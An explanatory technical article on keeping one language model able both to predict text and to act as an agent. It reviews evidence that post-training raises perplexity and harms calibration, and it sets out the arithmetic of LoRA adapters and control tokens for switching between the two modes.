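# Switching one language model between prediction and agent behaviour with adapters or control tokens

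## Prediction, agent behaviour and what it means to switch between them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on very large collections of documents, mostly from the web. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is any later training that shapes the model's behaviour, whether by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning. Developers use it to make the model answer questions, follow instructions, use tools and carry out tasks. It produces the assistants and agents that most people know, but it also makes the model worse at predicting arbitrary text. Several methods are meant to keep both abilities in one model and switch between them. Some attach an adapter, a small removable set of parameters that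 turns on agent behaviour. Others add a control token to the input, which is a special token that selects a kind of behaviour.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the difference between the two kinds of model with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text that could plausibly have come from a web page, including mentions of the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave a useful answer with the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The difference is now somewhat less clear because, as Lambert notes in his lecture slides, developers make base models more flexible with extra training at the end of pretraining and better mixtures of data.

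### Measuring prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as a token-by-token procedure. The model receives the true tokens up to some point in a document and returns a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The procedure then moves on one position and supplies that true token, even if the model gave another token a higher probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

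Suppose a base model gives the true next token in a document a probability of 0.30, for a loss of −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. After post-training, the model gives the same token a probability of 0.05, and the loss rises to 4.32 bits. The increase of 2.58 bits is log₂ 6, because the token is now six times less likely. Probabilities over the vocabulary must add up to one, so the missing 0.25 has gone to other tokens, perhaps ones that would begin a helpful reply. This change may make the model a better agent. If it happens across many tokens, it also makes the model worse at predicting how documents of this kind continue, though a single token is only weak evidence of that.

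Perplexity puts the average loss on a more intuitive scale. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

with natural logarithms, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. If every token in a text behaved like the one in the example, perplexity would be 3.3 for the base model and 20 for the post-trained one. If only one token in a hundred changed in that way, perplexity would rise by less than 2 per cent, so a good average can hide sharp local failures. Jurafsky and Martin add a caveat: the number of tokens depends on how the tokenizer cuts up the text, which makes perplexities hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. A base model and its post-trained descendant normally share one.

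A text predictor is a model that gives accurate probabilities for how any document continues, whether it is a repair manual or an angry forum post.

### From predictor to policy

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has received so far to its next action. In Lambert's thermostat example, the state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F. For a language model that works as an agent, the state is the text so far, including any replies from tools, and the action is the next token or, at a coarser level, the whole response. A text predictor is already a policy in a thin sense, since anyone can sample tokens from its distribution and treat them as actions, but post-training changes the standard that the distribution has to meet.

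Imitation training, also called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss function as pretraining but different documents. Developers collect prompts with good responses, wrap them in a template whose special tokens mark the speaker of each turn, and train the model on the result token by token. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million. The model still predicts text, but now it predicts what a competent assistant would write. On the open web, a question may be followed by an answer, another quiz question or an advertisement. After imitation training, the model assigns nearly all the probability to an answer, so sampling from it produces assistant behaviour.

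In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of training on fixed examples. A scoring function rates each response as a whole, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, or from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In its simplest form, the objective is the expected reward, J(π) = E[r(x)], with responses x drawn from the policy π. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the distribution that maximises this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or sequences if several tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. Such a collapse is acceptable for an agent that only ever needs one good answer,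 but not for a text predictor, because real documents contain many other continuations and the loss on a token with probability zero is infinite.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, here as the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over responses drawn from π, where π₀ is a frozen reference model. The objective becomes

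J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

and the coefficient β sets how much reward must be on offer to justify a given departure from the reference. Korbak and colleagues give the distribution that maximises it:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy starts from the reference distribution and tilts it towards reward.

In an invented example of this tilt, a reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and only the second earns a reward, of 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13 when β = 1, and 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01 when β = 0.25. In both cases the two unrewarded responses keep their ratio of five to two, before rounding, and in this sense the penalty preserves the shape of the original distribution. With the weaker penalty, however, their combined probability is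 only about 0.04.

The penalty is a poor guarantee of prediction for other reasons too. The reference model is usually the one that reinforcement learning started from, which in most recipes has already had imitation training and so has moved some way from the base model. The penalty is also computed only on responses that the policy generates for the training prompts, not on documents such as encyclopedia articles or court judgments. There is some evidence that the drift it measures matters more widely. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which divergence on the new task closely tracked the drop in performance on earlier tasks (R² = 0.96), but performance on earlier tasks is a different quantity from perplexity on documents. Many models now omit the penalty in reasoning training, according to *Notes on RLHF*, a weak source because it is a reader's summary of Lambert's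 book.

### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" for two different things, and a result about one is easily taken for a result about the other.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) use "world model" for the base model and contrast it with the "agent model" that post-training produces. They define world modelling as the ability to predict what comes next in arbitrary documents, and measure it mainly by perplexity.

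Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that serve language-model agents, mean a transition function. It takes the present state sₜ and a candidate action aₜ and returns a description of the state that would follow:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

An environment model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. The state may be a webpage, a terminal session or a conversation, and the output may be the page after a click, the result of a command or the user's reply. The survey stresses that the model's role is counterfactual, since it has to predict the results of actions that nobody has taken yet.

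A text predictor trained on many logs from a thermostat that always turns the heater on below 70°F could reach very low perplexity on the next log. None of the logs show the heater staying off at 65°F, so low perplexity on them is no evidence that the model can forecast that case. An environment model must be able to forecast it, because an agent weighing its options needs to compare what happens with the heater on and off. Conversely, a model trained to predict the next state of a web shop may do that well and be very bad at continuing a novel.

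The Bellman equation, which Li, Shi and colleagues quote from the theory of reinforcement learning, shows where an environment model enters an agent's choice:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The value V of a state is the highest total, over all actions a, of the immediate reward R plus the value of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probability P and by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An environment model estimates P, and a policy chooses a. Many current agents have no explicit estimate of P and map each observation directly to an action, which is why the 2026 survey describes them as largely reactive.

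### The mode variable

Li, Shi and colleagues argue that a predictor must keep the real uncertainty of human documents, while an agent that writes a long response or follows a plan has to reduce uncertainty about its own later steps. They conclude, without proving it, that some trade-off is unavoidable when capacity is fixed. Their argument applies most strongly to a model that uses a single distribution for both purposes.

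A switch relaxes this condition. It is one model of the form

p(x | history, z)

where x is the next token and z, the mode variable, takes one of two values. With z set to prediction, the model estimates what text, or what state of an environment, comes next. With z set to agent, it chooses outputs to complete a task or earn reward. The same history can then have two different continuations without contradiction.

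In the adapter method, z changes the weights. The model computes p(x | history; W) in prediction mode and p(x | history; W + A) in agent mode, where W is the frozen weights of the base model and A is what the adapter adds to them. In the control-token method, z changes the input. The weights stay the same in both modes, but the history gains a token c for the chosen mode, giving p(x | c, history; W). Jurafsky and Martin note that prompts change the context and the network's activations but not its weights, and the same is true of a control token once training is over. Because the adapter method keeps the base weights frozen, removing the adapter restores the original predictor exactly. With a control token, both behaviours come from the same trained weights, so they may still compete for capacity, and only measurement can establish how good either one is.

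Something must also set z. The router, as this component is known, can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or the model itself.

Prompting a base model to behave as an agent requires neither an adapter nor a control token, but Li, Shi and colleagues give two reasons why it falls short. A prompt almost never specifies the desired behaviour in full, and base models react so strongly to recent context that one incoherent token can derail what follows. If each token carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of error, a response of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error. They expect the true rate to be higher, because the model conditions on its own mistakes. To use a post-trained model for prediction, one could remove the chat template and feed it plain text, but the weights would remain as post-training left them. Unless developers mixed ordinary documents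 into post-training, it did not reward good prediction outside the template.

### Four tests of a switch

Prediction mode has to predict as well as the base model. For a text predictor, this means equal or lower perplexity on the same held-out documents with the same tokenizer, across many kinds of text. An environment model has to predict states at least as accurately as a model trained only to predict transitions.

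In agent mode, the switchable model has to act as well as a model trained only to act. For a fair comparison, the two should have the same base model, the same task data and a similar training budget, because beating a weak agent is little evidence that the switch works.

Behaviour trained in one mode must not leak into the other. This leakage needs its own test because averages can hide it. In prediction mode, a model might score well on perplexity and still predict a polite, well-organised answer whenever a document contains a question. In agent mode, it might finish its reply and then write the user's next message, as a base model would when continuing a transcript.

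Switching one model between modes must take less memory and time than using two separate models, the obvious alternative. Li, Shi and colleagues themselves suggest a system that decides when to call a predictor and when to call an agent. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes, and a second full copy takes another 140. An adapter with one per cent as many parameters adds 1.4 gigabytes. A control token adds almost no memory, but training has to cover both modes. Changing modes halfway through a task may also add time, because the model may have to reprocess text it has already read.

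An experiment can pass some of these tests without addressing others. For example, one that switches a model between translation and arithmetic can provide evidence about leakage and overhead, but not about whether a model can remain a text predictor while also being able to act as an agent.

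## What a language model loses when it is trained to act

*Predicting vs. Acting* provides the most direct evidence that post-training makes a language model worse at predicting text. Li and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base models. The models are now several generations old, but the paper compares a predictor with an agent, whereas many later studies test only whether training on one skill harms another.

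### The perplexity gap

The base models were Llama 2, from Meta, and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The agents were Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 (another descendant of Llama 2) and a post-trained OLMo. The authors call all of them RLHF models, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text:

- Wikipedia, the C4 web crawl and scientific papers from arXiv, all typical pretraining material
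- BBC news stories and arXiv papers that appeared after the models did
- Humpback, a set of instructions with responses
- three sets of conversations with assistants: OASST1 and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data

The post-trained models were consistently worse. This is unsurprising for web pages and encyclopedia articles, because post-training moves the model toward a different distribution. But the gap also appeared on the instruction and chat data, which resemble the data used in post-training. This is probably because such data contains replies of uneven quality by many writers, whereas a model that learns from rewards concentrates on replies that score well.

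The paper plots these gaps without tabulating them. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a separate comparison of language models, gives figures for two similar pairs. Perplexity rose by more than 4 from Llama 2 7B to its chat version, and by nearly 3 from OLMo 7B to a version trained on human preferences. Of 26 kinds of text on which the two Llama models differed clearly, the chat model did better on 17, including several features of narrative style and web markup. The base model did better on source attributions and archival formatting. A post-trained model can therefore get better at predicting many recognisable patterns while getting worse on average.

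Li and colleagues then continued to train both members of each pair on the target collections. The post-trained models still finished behind the base models, even on chat data, although the extra training might have closed the gap if post-training had changed only surface habits. But the base models started ahead and received the same extra training, so the result shows only that further training does not automatically restore the lost ability, which is all Li and colleagues claim. It leaves open whether a low-rank adapter can restore it.

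They also tested whether post-training had changed the ranking of possible next words or only their probabilities. They used the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one, on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word has to be guessed from the whole passage. The average number of wrong guesses rose from 7.62 to 9.99 for Llama 2 7B, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70B model. Exact-match accuracy fell from 68.4 to 56.7 per cent in the smaller model but only from 67.6 to 66.5 per cent in the larger one. In the 70B model, then, the first choice was right almost as often as before, but the ranking of the words below it got worse. Changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the whole distribution, cannot repair this because it doesn't change the order of the tokens.

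### Newer pairs of models

The closest replication on newer models is *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), which measured how well language models compress text. A compressor can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so the size of the compressed file measures the model's prediction loss. The paper found that post-training made models worse at predicting plain text, and more so in recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 than in older ones.

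Their clearest case is Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. Its score on their efficiency measure fell from 0.17628 for the base model to 0.15995 for the instruct model. The measure combines compression with the amount of computation, which is the same for both models, so the loss can be calculated from the scores. It was about 2.61 bits per token before post-training and 3.20 after, which means perplexity rose by about half, from 6.1 to 9.2.

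Yuan and colleagues attribute the greater damage in recent models to more advanced reinforcement learning. Their data cannot establish this, because the instruct models also went through imitation training and the model families differ in many other ways.

The basic perplexity result has held up on open models from 2025, though this repeat did not include the retraining test or the analysis of anchor spans, both described below. Outsiders also cannot run the comparison on a model whose base version is unavailable, so Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4. The same obstacle applies to the strongest closed models.

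### Concentration and anchor spans

Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the most probable token at each step, both on human text and on text the models had written themselves. The post-trained model's average was nearly 0.9 on its own text, while the base model's was well below 0.7 on both kinds of text.

On human text, the post-trained model gave a non-negligible probability (more than 10⁻⁸) to slightly more tokens than the base model did. The number dropped sharply only on the post-trained model's own text, so how concentrated its predictions are depends on what it has just read. A context that looks like its own writing already works a little like a switch to agent mode, but no corresponding context restores the base model's accuracy.

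A test of how this affects whole responses drew 100 responses from every model to each of 80 short prompts. It used nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value. Post-trained models are less varied to begin with, so to make the comparison fair, the value was set to 0.9 for them and 0.7 for the base models. With these settings, the two 70B models produced similar shares of distinct four-token sequences, 44 and 49 per cent.

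Even so, the post-trained models repeated themselves across samples in a way that the base models did not. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens for a prompt appeared in about 60 of its 100 responses. About a quarter of responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

The paper then aligns the 100 responses with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align protein and DNA sequences. It defines an anchor span as a string of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same aligned position in at least 20 per cent of the responses. When asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the post-trained Llama 2 70B produced the same anchor spans in the same order in nearly every response, with varied text between them. The base model's responses had no such shared structure. For anyone who wants diverse samples, increasing the variety of individual words does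 not restore the variety of plans.

The paper calls the skeleton an implicit blueprint and suggests that the model is in some sense thinking ahead. Its evidence comes from a simple linear predictor trained on the internal activations of Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The predictor could forecast each model's tokens up to three steps beyond the next one, and was more accurate for the chat version. This is weak evidence of planning because, as the paper acknowledges, more repetitive text is easier to forecast anyway. A second finding fits the idea of concentration better. The base model's activations forecast the chat model's text more accurately than the chat model's activations forecast the base model's text.

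### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability, 70 per cent should be correct. Perplexity already penalises poor calibration, but measuring calibration separately shows whether the model's confidence in an answer still indicates how likely that answer is to be correct.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.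 Instruct models were often overconfident.

The training objective explains much of the difference. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, the first right 60 per cent of the time and the second right the other 40 per cent. If a model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected log loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it favours probabilities that match how often each answer is right. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so the reward favours always giving the first answer.

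Imitation training uses the same log loss as pretraining, so it should do less harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and two models derived from it, one trained only by imitation and one trained by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Base models also became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering, so training to act is not the only cause of poor calibration.

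*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also studies Llama 2 and its chat version, one of the 2024 pairs. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, and the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased. The chat format itself may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

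Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at producing random draws from a target distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, where 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.203 for the Qwen2.5 7B base model and 0.540 for its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, scored 0.168, so further training does not by itself cause the loss. In the OLMo-2 family, the error grew at every stage of post-training. The base models also sampled poorly, and all of them failed on the targets with five options.

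Two findings limit conclusions about agents in general. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world distributions. In every pair, the instruct model did at least as well as its base model, though all the models scored poorly. A model can evidently retain knowledge of how common something is while its own probabilities get worse. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers worsens calibration, but adding a second reward improves it. The second reward goes to right answers that agree with the model's other samples and to wrong answers that disagree with them. So at least some of the loss comes from the choice of reward.

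### Forgetting under imitation and under reinforcement learning

By the measure of calibration, imitation looks the gentler method. Studies of forgetting mostly reach the opposite verdict, but they measure something else.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using reinforcement learning or imitation with dozens of settings for each. They then tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks, including exam questions, common-sense reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and hardly changed the benchmark scores. Imitation reached the same level on the new task but greatly lowered the benchmark scores, most of all in mathematics.

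Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the good responses a model already gives more likely, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point. Imitation moves the model towards text from elsewhere, which may be far from that point. To test this, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task. The model forgot little under the two methods that trained it on its own samples, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. It forgot more under the two that used fixed outside examples, even though one of these also used wrong answers. That method is closely related to DPO, so the miscalibrated Mistral model is not evidence against reinforcement learning on a model's own samples.

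The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes for the link between forgetting and KL divergence on the new task comes from a small image classifier. For the language models it was 0.71. In the image experiment, it was also possible to work out which correct labels would move the model least. Training the model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which supports the view that how far training moves the model matters more than the training method.

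These experiments tested one skill against another, and none of the six benchmarks measures perplexity on documents. Every language-model run also began with an instruct model, so any damage that the first round of post-training had done to prediction was present before the experiments started.

Several studies support *RL's Razor*, though their evidence is similarly limited. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction following after reinforcement learning on a family of distilled reasoning models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities, but learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical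 explanation. Even correct examples carry a style, and learning that style can change a model's earlier decisions as a side effect. The proof covers only a linear model that outputs a single token.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, disagree. They trained vision-language models with reinforcement learning on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and the models lost much of what they had learned on the earlier tasks. In their view, previous studies used tasks that were too familiar or too much alike. The usual KL penalty, which covers only prompts from the current task, did not help. They show that the loss on an old task has the bound

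|change in expected reward| ≤ B · √( (H/2) · D )

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies. The important point is where D has to be measured: on the old task's prompts and on text that the old policy writes. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two tasks are close.

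For a text predictor, the "old task" is predicting every kind of document. If a base model's probabilities were exactly right, the rise in its log loss after post-training would equal the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, measured on documents. Divergence measured on an agent's training prompts is at best a weak guide to divergence on documents. This may reconcile the forgetting studies with Yuan and colleagues' finding that heavily post-trained models are worse predictors. Reinforcement learning can do less damage than imitation in a short, controlled run, but a long pipeline that uses both can still do a lot of damage.

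### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

Li and colleagues argue that better training methods will not remove the conflict altogether. The argument starts from the way errors build up over a long response. With an independent error rate of ε per token, a text of ℓ tokens contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^ℓ

The paper prints this as 1 − P(error)^ℓ, which appears to be a misprint, because it would give a single-token text a 99.9 per cent chance of an error when the error rate is 0.1 per cent. With the corrected formula, the 63 per cent risk in the earlier example of 1,000 tokens falls to 9.5 per cent if the error rate is ten times lower. The paper treats the probability of an error as a lower bound on failure, which assumes that the agent never notices and repairs a mistake. That assumption poorly describes an agent that can run its code and read the error message.

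The second step concerns planning, which doesn't help an agent if its actions have no effect on what happens next. An agent does best when it can choose the next state freely. When a language model writes a long response, much of the uncertainty about what comes next is uncertainty about its own later tokens. Suppose that one plan earns a reward of 1 if the model follows it through and 0 otherwise, while a safe alternative always earns 0.7. The model should take the safe option if its probability of following through is 0.6, but the ambitious one if that probability is 0.95. An agent therefore benefits from being predictable, and anchor spans are one way to make it so. A predictor, by contrast, must preserve the uncertainty in its data. If half of all documents continue one way at some point and half continue another, it must give each continuation a probability of 0.5.

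Some trade-off is unavoidable for a model with only one distribution. If the agent's distribution π differs from the distribution of real documents p, using π for prediction adds KL(p, π) to the loss. This argument does not apply to a model with a mode variable, because the need to plan does not constrain the probabilities the model gives in prediction mode.

Two practical problems remain. Prediction and agent behaviour have to fit in the same network, and training one may disturb the other. These problems are easy to confuse because both look like forgetting.

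Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, separate them in a simple mathematical model. It has an old behaviour and a new one, and the learner already has a perfect copy of each. It only has to learn the weight β to place on the old behaviour. If the two never produce the same output, the loss from imitating new examples alone is

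log( 1 / (1 − β) )

This is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, although the model had room for both. If a fraction λ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, the best weight becomes β = λ rather than zero. The old behaviour survives under reinforcement learning in the paper's analysis, but that analysis assumes a target that explicitly includes it. A reward that gives the old behaviour no credit does not protect it in this way.

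The result means that forgetting after post-training does not by itself show that a model lacks capacity. It also suggests that a mode variable might reduce forgetting. The learner in the mathematical model has no input indicating which behaviour is wanted, so making one behaviour more likely makes the other less likely. With such an input, training on examples of agent behaviour need not lower any probabilities in prediction mode, except where changes to shared weights also affect that mode.

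There is little direct evidence on capacity, but it suggests the loss is small. ByteDance released two base versions of Seed-OSS-36B, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data in the mix and one without. Yuan and colleagues scored them at 0.17628 and 0.17633, a difference of about 0.002 bits per token by their formula. Full post-training of the same model worsened its prediction by about 0.59 bits per token. The network could evidently absorb a good deal of instruction data without becoming noticeably worse at prediction, as long as it was still being trained to predict. This is only one model, though, and the instruction data trained it to imitate examples, which is different from a long course of reinforcement learning.

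Larger models also seem to forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved away from their starting point, with smaller losses in larger models. This would be expected if limited capacity caused the forgetting, but a larger model may also keep its skills more separate, which would reduce interference. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise leave open whether the forgetting they measured comes from interference or limited capacity.

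A cleaner test would train one network on both objectives with an explicit mode variable, and compare it with two networks of the same size, each trained on only one objective. If the shared network predicted worse in prediction mode than the prediction-only network despite ample training on ordinary documents, and the gap shrank as the networks grew, limited capacity would be the more likely cause. If more training on documents closed the gap at the same size, the cause would be interference between the objectives, which a better training method can reduce.

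## Adapters that leave the predictor intact

An adapter avoids interference between prediction and agent behaviour by keeping them in separate parameters. The most common design is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for a different purpose, which was to adapt GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, to many tasks without storing a full copy for each one.

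### The low-rank correction

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. A layer multiplies its input, a vector x, by a matrix W₀ and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. The layer now computes

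h = W₀x + (α/r)B(Ax)

A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them to d numbers, and the layer adds these to its usual output.

At rank 1, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 0, −1), their product has the rows (3, 0, −1) and (6, 0, −2). Five numbers produce six, but the second row has to be a multiple of the first. At rank r, every row of the correction is a weighted sum of the same r rows. This restriction reduces the number of parameters LoRA has to train, but it may also keep an adapter from holding everything an agent has to learn.

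Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Each training step updates A and B but leaves W₀ unchanged.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so the adapter adds 131,072 parameters, or 0.78 per cent of the number in the original matrix. The number of added parameters is proportional to the rank.

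The total for a model depends on how many of its matrices have an adapter. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), adapters of rank 256 on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B have 0.70 billion parameters, which implies about 44 million at rank 16. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up the following memory:

| Arrangement | Memory for weights |
|---|---|
| Base model and a separate agent of the same size | 32 GB |
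| Base model and an adapter of rank 256 | 17.4 GB |
| Base model and an adapter of rank 16 | 16.1 GB |

The storage saving grows with the number of behaviours. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with LoRA and 35 TB as full copies. Each adapter was only 35 MB because it had rank 4 and modified two of the attention matrices in each layer.

### What switching off restores

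The layer computes W₀x separately from the correction, so software can turn the adapter off by skipping the correction. The model then performs the same calculation as the base model, with the same weights. It therefore gives every token in a document the same probability, and the document the same perplexity, however long the adapter trained and whatever it learned. This follows from the construction, so no experiment is needed. The adapter also can't affect prediction mode, provided it stays off for the whole text, including when the model computes any attention keys and values (the KV cache) that it reuses.

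Switching off an adapter is guaranteed to recover only the model that developers started from. If they start from a post-trained model and train an adapter to restore prediction, switching it off recovers the agent exactly, but they have to measure how good the predictor is.

A comparison of the two models can still show tiny differences. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on post-training software, explains that two programs with identical weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The programs may group requests differently or use different low-level routines, both of which affect rounding in the last bits. A test of exact recovery should therefore use the same software and settings for both runs.

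Merging the adapter can break the guarantee. To save computation, developers can add (α/r)BA to W₀ once and store the sum as a single matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the correction gives W₀ back, but this is only certain in exact arithmetic, and computers round the weights they store. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits, a weight is 0.998 and its correction is 0.0146. The sum is 1.0126, which the computer stores as 1.01. Subtracting the correction gives 0.9954, stored as 0.995 instead of the original 0.998. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits. Repeated merging and subtracting can add further errors. Keeping an untouched copy of W₀ avoids the problem, but uses up the memory that the adapter was meant to save.

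Leaving the adapter unmerged adds little arithmetic. For the example matrix, the correction adds 131,072 multiplications per token to the original 16.8 million. The added delay can be proportionally larger, because small operations use a graphics processor inefficiently. Hu and colleagues measured delays of 20 to 30 per cent on single short inputs for an older kind of adapter that adds extra layers in sequence. LoRA's correction can run alongside the main multiplication, so those figures do not apply directly to it.

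Changes outside the adapted matrices are easier to miss. Hu and colleagues froze the normalisation layers and bias terms, but some training recipes update normalisation layers or the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. If these weights are overwritten, switching off the LoRA correction doesn't restore them. Normalisation layers have few parameters, but every token passes through them. Storing both the original and changed weights solves the problem, but embeddings are large. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, a second table takes about 1 GB, many times more than a rank-16 adapter.

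Adding even one special token can affect prediction. The output layer assigns the new token a little probability, which lowers the probability of every other token unless the software blocks the new one in prediction mode.

Training the base weights together with the adapter defeats the purpose, because removing the adapter no longer restores the original weights W₀. Updating the base model later to improve its predictions also replaces W₀. Prediction mode then uses the new weights, and the adapter may no longer work well because it learned to correct the old ones.

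Switching off an adapter restores only the model that the developer froze. If that was an instruct model, any damage that post-training did to prediction remains. Serving the frozen weights at lower precision can also harm prediction. RadixArk describes a recipe for GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, that trains the adapter in BF16 and serves the base weights in an 8-bit format. Switching off that adapter returns the 8-bit copy, and developers should measure its perplexity because it may differ from the original's.

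### The disabled adapter as a reference model

Developers who use adapters for reinforcement learning routinely run the model with the adapter off. When they train all the weights, they have to keep a second copy of the model as the reference for the KL penalty. With an adapter, they can use the same model for both, with the adapter on for the model being trained and off for the reference.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, used this method to train a web agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba. The agent fills in forms by typing into fields, choosing options and clicking buttons. It trained on simulated pages, which a separate model generated by predicting the result of each action. The loss is

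L = (1/N) Σ m · [ −Â·ℓ + β·( e^(ℓ₀ − ℓ) − (ℓ₀ − ℓ) − 1 ) ]

The sum runs over the tokens in the agent's attempts. For each token, ℓ is its log probability with the adapter on and ℓ₀ its log probability with the adapter off. The mask m is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for everything else, and N is the number of tokens with m = 1. The advantage Â is positive if an attempt scored better than the average of several attempts at the same task and negative if it scored worse. Minimising −Â·ℓ therefore makes successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

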